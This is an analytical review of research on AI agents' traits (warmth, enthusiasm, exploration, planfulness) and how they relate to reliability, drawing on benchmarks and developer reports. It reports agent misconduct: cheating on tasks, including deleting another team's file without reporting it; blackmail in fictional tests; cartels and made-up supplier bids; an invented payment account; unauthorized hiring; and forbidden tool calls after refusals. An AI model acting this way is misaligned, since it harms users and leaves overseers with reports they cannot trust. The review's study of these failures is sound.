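Current models can still have difficulty balancing warmth and accuracy. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and found them often sycophantic but rarely cold. A prompt that stressed accuracy reduced sycophancy in every model, but seven then failed more often to acknowledge users' feelings or views when they should have. In a smaller test of four models, even a prompt that explicitly permitted warmth had this side effect in two.

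Shi and colleagues also found a hint of a tradeoff when they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B with a reward centred on empathy. Its counselling score rose from 3.6 to 3.9 out of 5, while its TriviaQA and MASK scores each fell by about 6 points. They did only one run and trained no comparison model on a different reward, so the result is open to the same objection they raised against the original study.

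### The experiment that would decide

The missing comparison is straightforward to run. Researchers could train each of the original study's five models separately on four versions of the replies in its 1,617 conversations: as ChatGPT wrote them, reworded by GPT-4o with no change of tone, warm, and cold. The reworded version would show whether rewriting alone has an effect. All four versions would need the same training settings and several runs each, and the resulting models would need to be tested on the original free-text questions, with and without false beliefs and sadness.

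If the models trained on ChatGPT's own replies made as many errors as the warm models, the training data would explain the extra errors. Warmth would be the cause if their error rates stayed close to those of the original models. An intermediate result would show how much each contributes, and the answer might well differ between Llama-8b and Llama-70b.

Leaving the replies alone would also keep habits that cold rewriting removes. Ibrahim and colleagues selected a sixth of their conversations by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize". The search was meant to find refusals, but it would also have found replies in which ChatGPT apologized for earlier mistakes. The warm Mistral-Small may have learned from such replies to apologize for an imaginary mix-up. Cold rewriting probably deleted most of these apologies, so comparing warm with cold models can't separate the effect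 of a friendly tone from that of a learned habit of backing down.

A further version could reduce forgetting by having each model write its own replies to the 1,617 conversations and then train on warm and plain versions of those replies. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that models forget less when they train on text they produced themselves than when they imitate someone else's. Any remaining gap would be much harder to attribute to the data.

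### What follows for work with tools

People rarely tell a coding agent that they feel sad, so the largest emotional effect in the original study matters little for this kind of work. False beliefs matter more, because users often tell an agent what they think is causing a bug, and they are often wrong. If warmth makes a model more likely to accept a mistaken guess, a warm agent could spend a long task repairing the wrong part of a program. The 7.4-point rise in errors on plain questions also occurred without any emotional content. However, answering a question about Scottish politics is very different from making a tool call, and an agent can check many of its beliefs by running the code.

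If Shi and colleagues are right, a company could weaken an agent by giving it a further round of chat training in any tone, and telling it to sound less friendly would not help. Their results on HumanEval, a coding test, give some support to this. Qwen3's score fell from 76% to 63% whether it was trained on the original replies or on warm ones. The other two models lost little or nothing, and warm replies did no worse than the originals in any of the three. The remedy would be to include tool-use tasks in the training data, though matching the data to some tasks may not protect others. The smaller training set contained no code, and after adaptive training on it Llama's HumanEval score fell from 43% to 32%.

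The user's tone can affect an agent's performance even when the agent's own tone is unchanged. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) reworded requests to email assistants while keeping the task the same. On 90 office tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded 91% of the time with the original wording. Its success rate fell by 8.5 points when the user sounded stressed or frustrated, 12.2 points when the wording was formal and 10.7 points when it was indirect, so the drop was not specific to emotional wording. With formal and indirect requests, the agents mostly failed by leaving out required actions rather than by taking unwanted ones.

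*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) also simulates emotional customers, in 580 tool-use tasks modelled on τ-bench. The best agent, GLM-5.3, succeeded 78.6% of the time on average but completed only 66.5% of the tasks on all three tries. That second figure dropped to 31.7% when a different model played the customer, so the results depend heavily on how the customer is simulated. Both benchmarks vary the user but not the agent's character. Running them on the plain, warm and cold models from the experiment above would test whether an agent's warmth makes it skip steps or agree to the wrong ones.

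## What records of agents at work show

The experiments in the last three sections changed a trait on purpose, but they mostly scored short answers. Records of agents at work cover long tasks with real tools and dozens of models. Because nobody changed one trait while keeping everything else constant, these records can show whether a habit correlates with success or failure, but not whether the habit was the cause.

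### Finding a model's habits in its runs

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected records of 345,667 agent runs from 21 public benchmarks, covering tasks such as customer service, software engineering and scientific research. They removed unsuitable runs, such as very short ones, then kept at most 30 for each combination of model, task type and harness. This left 27,803 runs by 80 models in 50 harnesses.

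A language model labelled each of the 947,383 steps by what the agent was doing, such as planning, reasoning or executing a command. The researchers turned these labels into 211 features of each run, including how often a plan followed an evaluation. Another 107 features came from LIWC-22, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns and polite expressions.

Raw counts would mix a model's habits with the effects of its surroundings, which can be large. In the long-task experiments by Khanal and colleagues, giving agents a notebook for storing observations lowered Kimi K2.5's average score on tasks of over half an hour from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhao and colleagues therefore split each feature into parts:

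value in one run = overall average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

They then subtracted the task and harness effects. For example, if a harness makes every model state 20 extra plans per 100 steps, they would subtract those 20 before comparing the models. This works only when several models have used the same harness, so they left out harnesses that only one model had used. It also assumes that a harness affects every model equally. If a harness made Claude chattier but had no effect on GPT, the adjustment would not correct for that difference.

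Each feature then had to pass three filters:

1. When the researchers split a model's runs on one type of task into two random halves, the halves had to give similar averages (a correlation of at least 0.7). Of the 318 features, 179 passed.
2. Models that scored high on the feature in one type of task had to score high in other types too (an average correlation of at least 0.3). This left 118.
3. At least 10% of the remaining variation had to be between models rather than between runs of the same model. This left 79.

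Models have recurring habits at work, including habits of style. Their use of words expressing curiosity, politeness and positive emotion was correlated across task types, with average correlations of 0.61, 0.48 and 0.47 respectively. But for all 79 features, most of the variation was between runs of the same model. For positive emotion, only 13% was between models.

The second filter also removed 61 features that were consistent within one type of task but carried over weakly or not at all to others. So a model can have a habit in one kind of work but not in another, although most of these habits are small matters of wording and procedure.

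### The six factors and what they count

Many of the 79 features rise and fall together, so Zhao and colleagues used factor analysis to reduce them to six factors. The table shows what raises a model's score on each factor and how the scores correlate with success rate and release date.

| Factor | What raises the score | Correlation with success | Correlation with release date |
|---|---|---|---|
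| Planful | Stating the next step almost every time, mixing kinds of action | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Deliberate | Analyzing the last result before acting | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| Talkative | Full sentences, with articles and pronouns | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Responsible | "We", "you", "please", "thanks" | −0.31 | −0.68 |
| Energetic | "Let me check", "Great, I can see" | −0.20 | −0.53 |
| Absolutist | "Not", "never", "all", "always" | −0.11 | −0.06 |

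The factor names are the researchers' own labels, and some are misleading. "Responsible" measures something like warmth, so an agent could delete the wrong file and still score high by writing politely and saying "we". "Talkative" measures the form of sentences rather than their number, so an agent that writes very little can score high. "Energetic" is the closest to a curious, enthusiastic manner. The dictionary's curiosity words contribute most to it, but in an agent's log, many of those words probably come from remarks about looking and checking.

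No factor measures inventiveness or initiative, meaning acting beyond the request. Success is only one part of procedural reliability. The study therefore mainly tests whether agents with an engaging style perform worse on tasks.

The responsible and energetic factors both correlate negatively with success, although the correlation for energetic is not statistically significant. Planful is the only factor with a significant positive correlation.

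The planful result depends on the language model's labels, which were not very accurate. When a person labelled 56 of the same steps, agreement on planning was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The person found planning in 11 steps and the model found it in 22. Agreement on evaluation and reflection was no better than chance, yet the features that contribute most to the planful factor involve planning that follows evaluation or reflection. Such labelling errors would usually shrink the differences between models rather than create them, but they make it hard to know what the factor measures.

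The planful score may also partly measure how much of a model's reasoning is visible. Almost every OpenAI model scored below average on it, but OpenAI does not release its models' raw reasoning, so a model that planned there would appear not to plan.

### Newer models are both abler and terser

The bigger problem is that release date correlates with both wording and performance. Newer models use fewer polite and enthusiastic phrases, and they are also better at agent work because developers have improved their training in many ways. Warm wording would therefore correlate with failure even if style had no effect.

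A partial correlation estimates what remains after allowing for release date. If r(style, success) is the correlation between style and success, and the other two terms work the same way, then:

partial r = [r(style, success) − r(style, date) × r(success, date)] / √[(1 − r(style, date)²)(1 − r(success, date)²)]

Zhao and colleagues do not give the correlation between success and date, so the table tries two plausible values.

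| Factor | Reported correlation with success | If success and date correlate at 0.3 | If they correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Responsible | −0.31 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Energetic | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0.46 between success and date would be enough to explain the whole link between polite wording and failure, and 0.38 would be enough for energetic wording. For planful wording, the correlation would have to reach 0.90, so progress over time is less likely to explain that result. Even so, the result doesn't justify the researchers' statement that planfulness "directly aids task success", because developers who train models to plan may also train them better in other ways.

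The success figures are raw averages, so a model that attempted harder tasks looks worse. Where possible, the researchers also chose equal numbers of successful and failed runs for each combination of model, task type and harness. A model that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 60% could then both appear to succeed about half the time, which would hide much of the difference that the correlations are meant to explain.

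Evidence from individual models is mixed. Sierra found Claude Opus 4.7 better than Opus 4.6 at stopping at the right point, and Opus 4.7 also scored 0.9 standard deviations lower on "energetic". That fits a tradeoff between enthusiasm and staying in scope. But Kimi K3 had the second-lowest "energetic" score of all and one of the highest "planful" scores, and it was still the model that most often overstepped by treating questions as instructions in Lim and Neo's test.

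Comparisons like these are rough. The results appear to list Claude Opus 4.5 twice, once with a date in its name and once without. The two entries differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on five of the factors and by 3.0 on the absolutist factor. Two models picked at random would differ by about 1.1 on average, so the scores distinguish models. But small gaps mean little, and the absolutist scores are unreliable.

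### Self-described personality and behaviour

Zhao and colleagues also compared the six factors with the models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire. They paired planful and deliberate with conscientiousness, responsible with agreeableness, and energetic with extraversion. Energetic correlated with extraversion at 0.07, and planful with conscientiousness at 0.12. Responsible correlated with agreeableness at 0.20, but in the wrong direction. None of these correlations was statistically significant. In people, self-reported traits correlate with matching behaviour at around 0.30.

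The reported p-values imply a sample of about 65 models, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.13 to 0.35 for the correlation between planful and conscientiousness. That link could therefore still be as strong as it is in people. But there is no sign that a questionnaire predicts how a model will behave as an agent, which is another reason to be careful with the earlier studies that measured personality this way.

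### Meltdown or varied tool use?

Khanal and colleagues suggest a more direct way that exploration could hurt an agent. In 23,392 runs by ten open models, they looked for "meltdown", in which an agent stops making coherent progress and begins to loop, contradict itself or invent tool results. On tasks that would take a person over two hours, they detected meltdown in 19% of runs by DeepSeek V3 and 13% of runs by MiniMax M2.5, the two best models on those tasks. Most of the weaker models almost never melted down.

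The researchers call this a paradox. They think strong models attempt ambitious, complicated strategies that usually work but sometimes spiral out of control, while weak models follow simple routines that avoid this but never finish the task. If the researchers are right, exploratory behaviour makes an agent both more capable and more likely to break down.

Whether the evidence supports this depends on how they detected meltdown. They looked at which tools the agent had used in its last five calls and computed the entropy of the mix:

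H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is each tool's share of the five calls. They counted a meltdown when H exceeded 1.711 bits and was higher than five calls earlier. The table shows the entropy of some typical patterns.

| Last five tool calls | Entropy | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| The same tool five times | 0 | No |
| One tool three times, two others once each | 1.37 | No |
| Two tools twice each, a third once | 1.52 | No |
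| One tool twice, three others once each | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five different tools | 2.32 | Yes |

The detector therefore goes off when an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls and its previous calls were less varied. An agent that sensibly fixes a bug by listing a folder, reading a file, looking something up on the web, writing the correction and running the tests would set it off. An agent that repeatedly runs the same failing command would not, because its entropy would be zero.

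This doesn't fit the researchers' account of meltdown. They say entropy crosses the threshold when an agent repeatedly calls one tool with small changes, but that lowers entropy. Their example of disorganized tool use (read, write, read, search, read, write) has an entropy of only 1.46 bits, too low to count as a meltdown. Their harness also stopped any run in which the agent made the same call with the same arguments three times in six steps, so some of the clearest loops ended early.

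They also did not check the detector against runs that people had judged to be meltdowns, leaving that comparison to future work. They set the thresholds from 1,590 runs on short tasks. The success rates they report allow a partial check. On tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, the detector flagged 10% of DeepSeek V3's runs, but the model failed only about 7%, so at least a quarter of the flagged runs must have ended in complete success.

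The "paradox" may arise because better models use more kinds of tools, especially on very long tasks. Ability isn't the whole explanation, because Kimi K2.5 did almost as well as DeepSeek V3 on those tasks and the detector flagged only 4% of its runs. Some of the flagged runs may be breakdowns, but the measure can't distinguish them from competent work. A fair test would have people read flagged and unflagged runs by the same model without knowing which were which.

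Khanal and colleagues also found that, for the four best models, the variance in success was about 2.4 to 2.6 times as high on long tasks as on short ones. Most of this difference follows from the success rates, so it doesn't show that strong models are erratic. If a model succeeds with probability p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50%. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded on 94% of the shorter tasks and 83% of the longer ones, which alone raises the variance from 0.057 to 0.140, a factor of 2.4. Khanal and colleagues likewise interpret the result as a sign of ability rather than instability.

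### Do new ideas improve the work?

Inventiveness is different from varied tool use, and *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured it more directly. Its agents entered ten past machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. Each run allowed up to eight hours and ten complete attempts. The main agents used GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, which are now well behind the best models.

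The researchers measured novelty in two ways, both on a scale from 0 to 4. The first compared each attempt with the agent's earlier attempts in the same run. Adjusting a setting counted as routine, while moving from a single model to a combination of several scored higher. The second compared each attempt with 877 to 3,747 public solutions written by people for the same competition. GPT-5 assigned the scores, and those for the first kind of novelty correlated at 0.73 with human judgements of 300 attempts.

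Over a run, the agents' results improved while their attempts became less novel compared with their earlier ones. At first, about 75% of the behaviour that the researchers classified in Qwen3-32B's reasoning concerned trying fundamentally different approaches. By the end, this had fallen to about 25%, and over half concerned tuning the existing approach.

Some of the fall in novelty comes from the measure itself, because later attempts have more earlier ones to resemble. The human competitors' novelty also fell, but more slowly. Given March's distinction between exploration and exploitation, we would also expect a decline from someone with a deadline.

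Changes in novelty from one attempt to the next had almost no correlation with changes in score (−0.02 for GPT-5 and 0.06 for Qwen3-32B in the same harness). So trying something more unusual did not reliably raise or lower the score. However, this comparison measures only the immediate effect. If an agent tries a new approach, does slightly worse, and then beats its old score after two rounds of tuning, the comparison doesn't count the later gain as an effect of the new approach.

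The comparison also doesn't account for how often the agents' code failed. The researchers counted an attempt only once the code ran and received a score, and they treated earlier failures as part of the same attempt. GPT-5's code succeeded 45% of the time and Qwen3-32B's 26%. If code for unusual ideas crashes more often, inventiveness makes an agent slower and less dependable, but these correlations wouldn't show it.

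GPT-5's solutions were also more unusual than those of human medalists. Their novelty score, measured against the public solutions, was 1.42, compared with 0.74 for gold-medal solutions, 0.52 for silver and 0.29 for bronze. Among the medalists, novelty rose with each tier, so inventiveness and good results can go together. But GPT-5 usually couldn't turn its unusual ideas into accurate predictions, and only 17 of its 80 runs reached the level of any medal.

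In one run, GPT-5 had to identify diseases in photographs of cassava leaves. It started with a conventional method and reached a highly unusual one by its fourth attempt, then kept refining that method while accuracy stayed the same for six attempts in a row. It could invent a method but didn't recognize that the method had reached its limit. More exploration later in the run might have helped, which is the opposite of what a simple tradeoff predicts.

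### Dropping a tool that has stopped working

An agent also needs to explore when something it relies on breaks without warning. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without notice. The agents handled scheduling requests over 90 turns, using three groups of tools that did the same job. Only one group worked at any time, and in most runs the working group changed several times. An agent could learn of a change only from failed calls.

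Ye measured how rigid each model was by how often it called the same combination of tool groups on every turn between two changes. A request counted as complete if the agent used a working tool, along with any supporting tools it needed, and avoided actions with side effects, such as sending an email the user hadn't asked for. Extra calls to broken tools didn't count against the agent. The table gives the share of requests completed after a tool group that had never worked before became the working one.

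| Model | Periods with one fixed routine | Requests completed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 66% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 66% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 varied its tool use the most and also completed the most requests. It tended to call working and broken tools together, which wastes calls but reduces the damage from a sudden change. Gemini often settled on a group of tools that no longer worked. GPT-5.5 would probably score as more disordered than Gemini on the meltdown study's entropy measure.

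GPT-5.5's variety was also fairly safe. The model tried several ways to look something up, and a request with an unauthorized side effect would not have counted as complete. This supports the first section's distinction between looking and changing. An agent can explore a lot while gathering information without making unauthorized changes to the user's files or messages.

With only four models, we can't separate the effect of varied tool use from general ability, since GPT-5.5 was also the most capable. Varied tool use didn't always help GPT-5.5, either. In a longer sequence of changes that ended with a new group, its completion rate was 69%, about the same as MiMo-V2.5's 68%.

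Ye then told the agents to reuse whichever tool had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. Ye measured the effect with a stricter score, which multiplies the shares of calls that went to working tools after each change. An agent that sent half its calls to working tools after each of two changes would score 0.25, even if it completed every request. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini barely improved.

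So GPT-5.5 could hedge by default and work in a disciplined way when told to, without any change to its weights. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed tradeoff between varied and orderly behaviour, at least in choosing tools. The weaker models showed neither useful variety nor the ability to follow the instruction.

### Rare cheating and frequent guessing

Recent results for two versions of OpenAI's Astra model suggest that reliable models aren't reliable in every respect, which complicates the question of whether exploration harms reliability.

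Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. In December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models tested, at 0.8%, while Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

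The earlier GPT-6 Astra did much worse on a test of whether models decline to answer questions they would get wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that at maximum effort it guessed on 51% of the questions it could not answer correctly. This figure, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, can sound worse than it is because it leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. A model with this rate that answered 60% of all questions correctly would answer about 20% wrongly and decline to answer the other 20%.

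The two results come from different model versions, but both could be true of a single model. Gray Swan tests what an agent does when a shortcut is available, while AA-Omniscience consists of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics and penalizes wrong answers. A model can respect every boundary in a shared file store and still be too confident about an obscure date. To a user, crossing a boundary and being overconfident are both failures of honesty or care, but a single reliability score would hide the difference between them.

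"Hallucination rate" can refer to very different measurements. OpenAI's launch post gave a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, and Fortune (2026) found that the company changed it to 2% within hours. Neither number can measure the same thing as the 51% from Artificial Analysis, so a claim that one model hallucinates less than another means little without the name of the test.

A low hallucination rate doesn't always mean a better model. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can achieve that by declining nearly every question it can't answer, however few it gets right. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, which reflects both knowledge and guessing.

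Exploration and unreliability are also most alike when a model guesses, and they differ mainly in their consequences. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that a model should never make up a fact, but that attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as coding a new feature. A coding agent can run the program and discard a bad idea, whereas a reader may have no way to check a confident answer. Ideally, a model would try uncertain ideas when it can test them and otherwise say that it doesn't know.

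An agent doesn't seem to need a lively manner to guess too much. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest energetic score of any model in Zhao and colleagues' study, and Artificial Analysis gave it a hallucination rate of 92%. This is only one model, and the two measurements come from different settings, but a developer who made an agent sound flatter could not count on it to guess less.

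## Developers' reports of traits crossing between conversation and tool use

Unlike outsiders studying agent records, developers can inspect the rewards and training data behind a habit, so their reports are the best place to look for a conversational trait that training carried over into tool use. But companies choose which episodes to publish, and their accounts often mix what staff measured with what they only suspect.

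### OpenAI's goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a playful personality. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that it was overfamiliar, so staff checked for verbal tics. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

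Goblin mentions became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time staff noticed that they were concentrated in responses from Nerdy, a personality ChatGPT offered whose system prompt described a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without that personality.

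The system prompt explained part of this, but OpenAI also found a cause in training. Staff compared the scores of the model's attempts at the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the attempts with creature words higher. The percentage doesn't measure how much higher those scores were.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The rates themselves could still differ widely. For example, if mentions rose from 10 to 30 per 1,000 responses with the prompt and from 0.1 to 0.3 without it, both rates would have tripled.

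OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then strengthened the habit:

1. The reward gives high scores to playful answers.
2. Some of those answers happen to contain a goblin, so training makes goblins more likely along with playfulness.
3. The model mentions goblins more often in its later attempts.
4. Some of the model's own outputs become examples for fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning on those examples strengthens the habit, and can spread it to settings where the original reward never applied.

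A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees testing it in Codex noticed the habit immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it.

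OpenAI measured the reward's preference for goblins and the parallel rise in mentions, but inferred the feedback loop from them. It did not report training a comparison model without the Nerdy reward. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but this is weak evidence of a feedback loop. That personality had produced two thirds of the mentions, so removing it would lower the total even if the model's other answers stayed the same.

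The evidence from Codex is also informal. OpenAI does not say how often Codex mentioned goblins, and it remarks that Codex is itself "quite nerdy", so Codex's standing instructions may have encouraged the habit. Still, this is the best-documented case of a playful conversational trait appearing in an agent. The trait was a verbal habit, and OpenAI reports no loss of task quality. It contrasts the goblins with ordinary bugs, which show up as a sudden drop in a test score.

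### Repeating the goblin experiment in small models

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how far such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B under one system prompt on answers containing the word "goblin", then tested the models under other prompts. Repeating this across 15 training prompts and three other behaviours (sycophancy, shorter reasoning and cheating on coding tests) produced 120 fine-tuned models.

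Their main measure was the rate of a behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. A large gap means the behaviour was mostly confined to the training prompt. When they trained Llama under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60% of answers under that prompt and 51% under others, a gap of about 9 percentage points, so the habit spread widely. When they trained a model under a prompt describing a playful mentor, the gap was 62 points.

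The researchers propose that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training changes this shared character if the training prompt already produces a similar one, but if the prompt is more unusual, the change stays limited to that prompt. They measured similarity by comparing the model's average internal activity under each prompt with its activity under no special prompt. Prompts further from the default tended to show a larger gap, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

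The later rounds of training may explain why the goblins spread well beyond the Nerdy personality. Nerdy sounds a lot like the playful mentor, so on this account we might have expected them to stay mostly within it. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no special prompt, then trained it to be sycophantic under other prompts. The gap for sycophancy fell from 20.7 points to 7.4, so the earlier training made an unrelated habit spread further. But these models learned from examples rather than rewards, and both are far smaller than GPT-5.5.

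### A shopkeeper trained to be helpful

A habit of pleasing people would affect an agent's work more than a habit of mentioning goblins. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes a shop in the company's San Francisco office that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler. Claudius had instructions in its system prompt to make a profit.

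Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube, and it sold other metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking. One employee asked why it offered staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius praised the point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

Anthropic speculated that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. That fits the discounts but not every failure. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. An agent too eager to please would presumably have ordered the cans. For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, which looks more like inaccuracy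 than excessive kindness.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a second report published that December, describes a later phase in which the shop did better and weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to verify the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic.

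If helpfulness training did cause the original problem, a procedure in the harness apparently contained it without retraining. But Anthropic had also replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, improved the prompts, and added tools, including one that always showed Claudius what it had paid for an item. Employees, who were the customers, also grew tired of asking for deals. The shop's results can't show how much each change contributed.

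Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, another agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic thinks Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both agents ran on the same underlying model.

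The two agents also carried a more obvious conversational habit into their work. Staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and Cash had spent the night exchanging ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence" in a channel meant for business. Anthropic says this resembles a pattern it had already described in its Claude 4 models. More forceful prompting eventually dealt with it.

Some of the second-phase mistakes came from initiative rather than warmth. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone.

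Later Claude models have erred in the opposite direction in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated version of the business. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel with competing agents, Futurism reports. Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average final balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The model made up supplier bids, broke agreements with other agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

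Agents in the simulation are told to do whatever it takes to maximize their balance, a stronger instruction than Claudius received, and neither report compares the models' manner in conversation. The contrast therefore doesn't show that newer models are less kind. It does suggest that a model trained as a helpful assistant need not be too generous in business. The less generous agent was still unreliable, because it made up bids.

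### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Researchers can make a more controlled comparison with refusals, because they can give a model the same harmful request with and without tools. The results show whether a tendency learned mostly in conversation carries over to tool calls, although refusing is not an exploratory trait.

Anthropic found this gap in its own safety training. When it trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the alignment data was ordinary chat without tools. In fictional tests where the model worked as an agent, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer up to 96% of the time. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of its later research, describes how it looked for the cause by running a scaled-down version of the training on a smaller model. The rate of serious misbehaviour in the agent tests fell only slightly, mostly early in the training.

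Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured the gap across five open models in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote matched requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, for plain chat and for models with tools. A program then checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or filling in an approval field with "skip_approval". The table shows how often a model made an unsafe tool call in response to a request it had refused in chat. The last two columns show the results separately for two of the three kinds of system prompt they used.

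| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that became unsafe tool calls | With a neutral prompt | With a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, so they would have looked about equally safe in a chat test, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over to tool use more than twice as often. Command R's low figure is less impressive than it looks, because it used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those uses was unsafe.

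The two settings differed in wording as well as tools. The chat requests never mentioned tools, while the others named specific tools to use, so part of the gap may come from wording that pushed the model to act. The size of the improvement with a safety reminder also shows how much the prompt matters, at least for Gemma and Llama.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the models. They computed a direction for refusal in much the same way as a persona vector, using harmful and harmless requests. Activity along this direction was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and weaker activity predicted unsafe tool calls in all five.

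Restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. So the same internal feature influences both settings, as we would expect from a single set of weights, but it is weaker during tool use and explains only part of the behaviour. A playful trait might weaken in the same way when a model starts using tools, though nobody has tested this.

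A model's words and actions can conflict even within a single run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested how six commercial and open models responded to attempts to obtain sensitive data. With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but also made a forbidden tool call in 211 of them (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of its refusals. With a safety reminder instead, the rate ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2.

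These figures may exaggerate the contradiction, because Cartagena and Teixeira judged refusal from the final message, after all the tool calls. A model that opened a file, saw private records and then declined to share them would be counted as refusing a forbidden action while also taking it. Opening the records would already be a privacy breach, but the model might have changed course after seeing them rather than contradicted itself.

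Claude's lead also came mainly from using tools less. With a neutral prompt, it avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden ones only 11% to 24% of the time. A model that carried its caution from chat into tool use would make the permitted calls and skip the forbidden ones, but these results show little of that.

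### Training on advice that changed what agents did

Anthropic's later work shows that chat training can also change how a model behaves as an agent, which gives developers some reason to fear that playfulness could spread to agents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured its behaviour in three fictional agent tests. Each test gave the model a chance to reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage of research or framing someone for a crime.

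The researchers began with training data very similar to the tests, in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept only transcripts where the model resisted acting unethically. For a second version, they gave the model extra instructions to take ethics and honesty seriously while it wrote its answers, then removed those instructions before training. In these answers, the model made the same decisions but reasoned more about its values.

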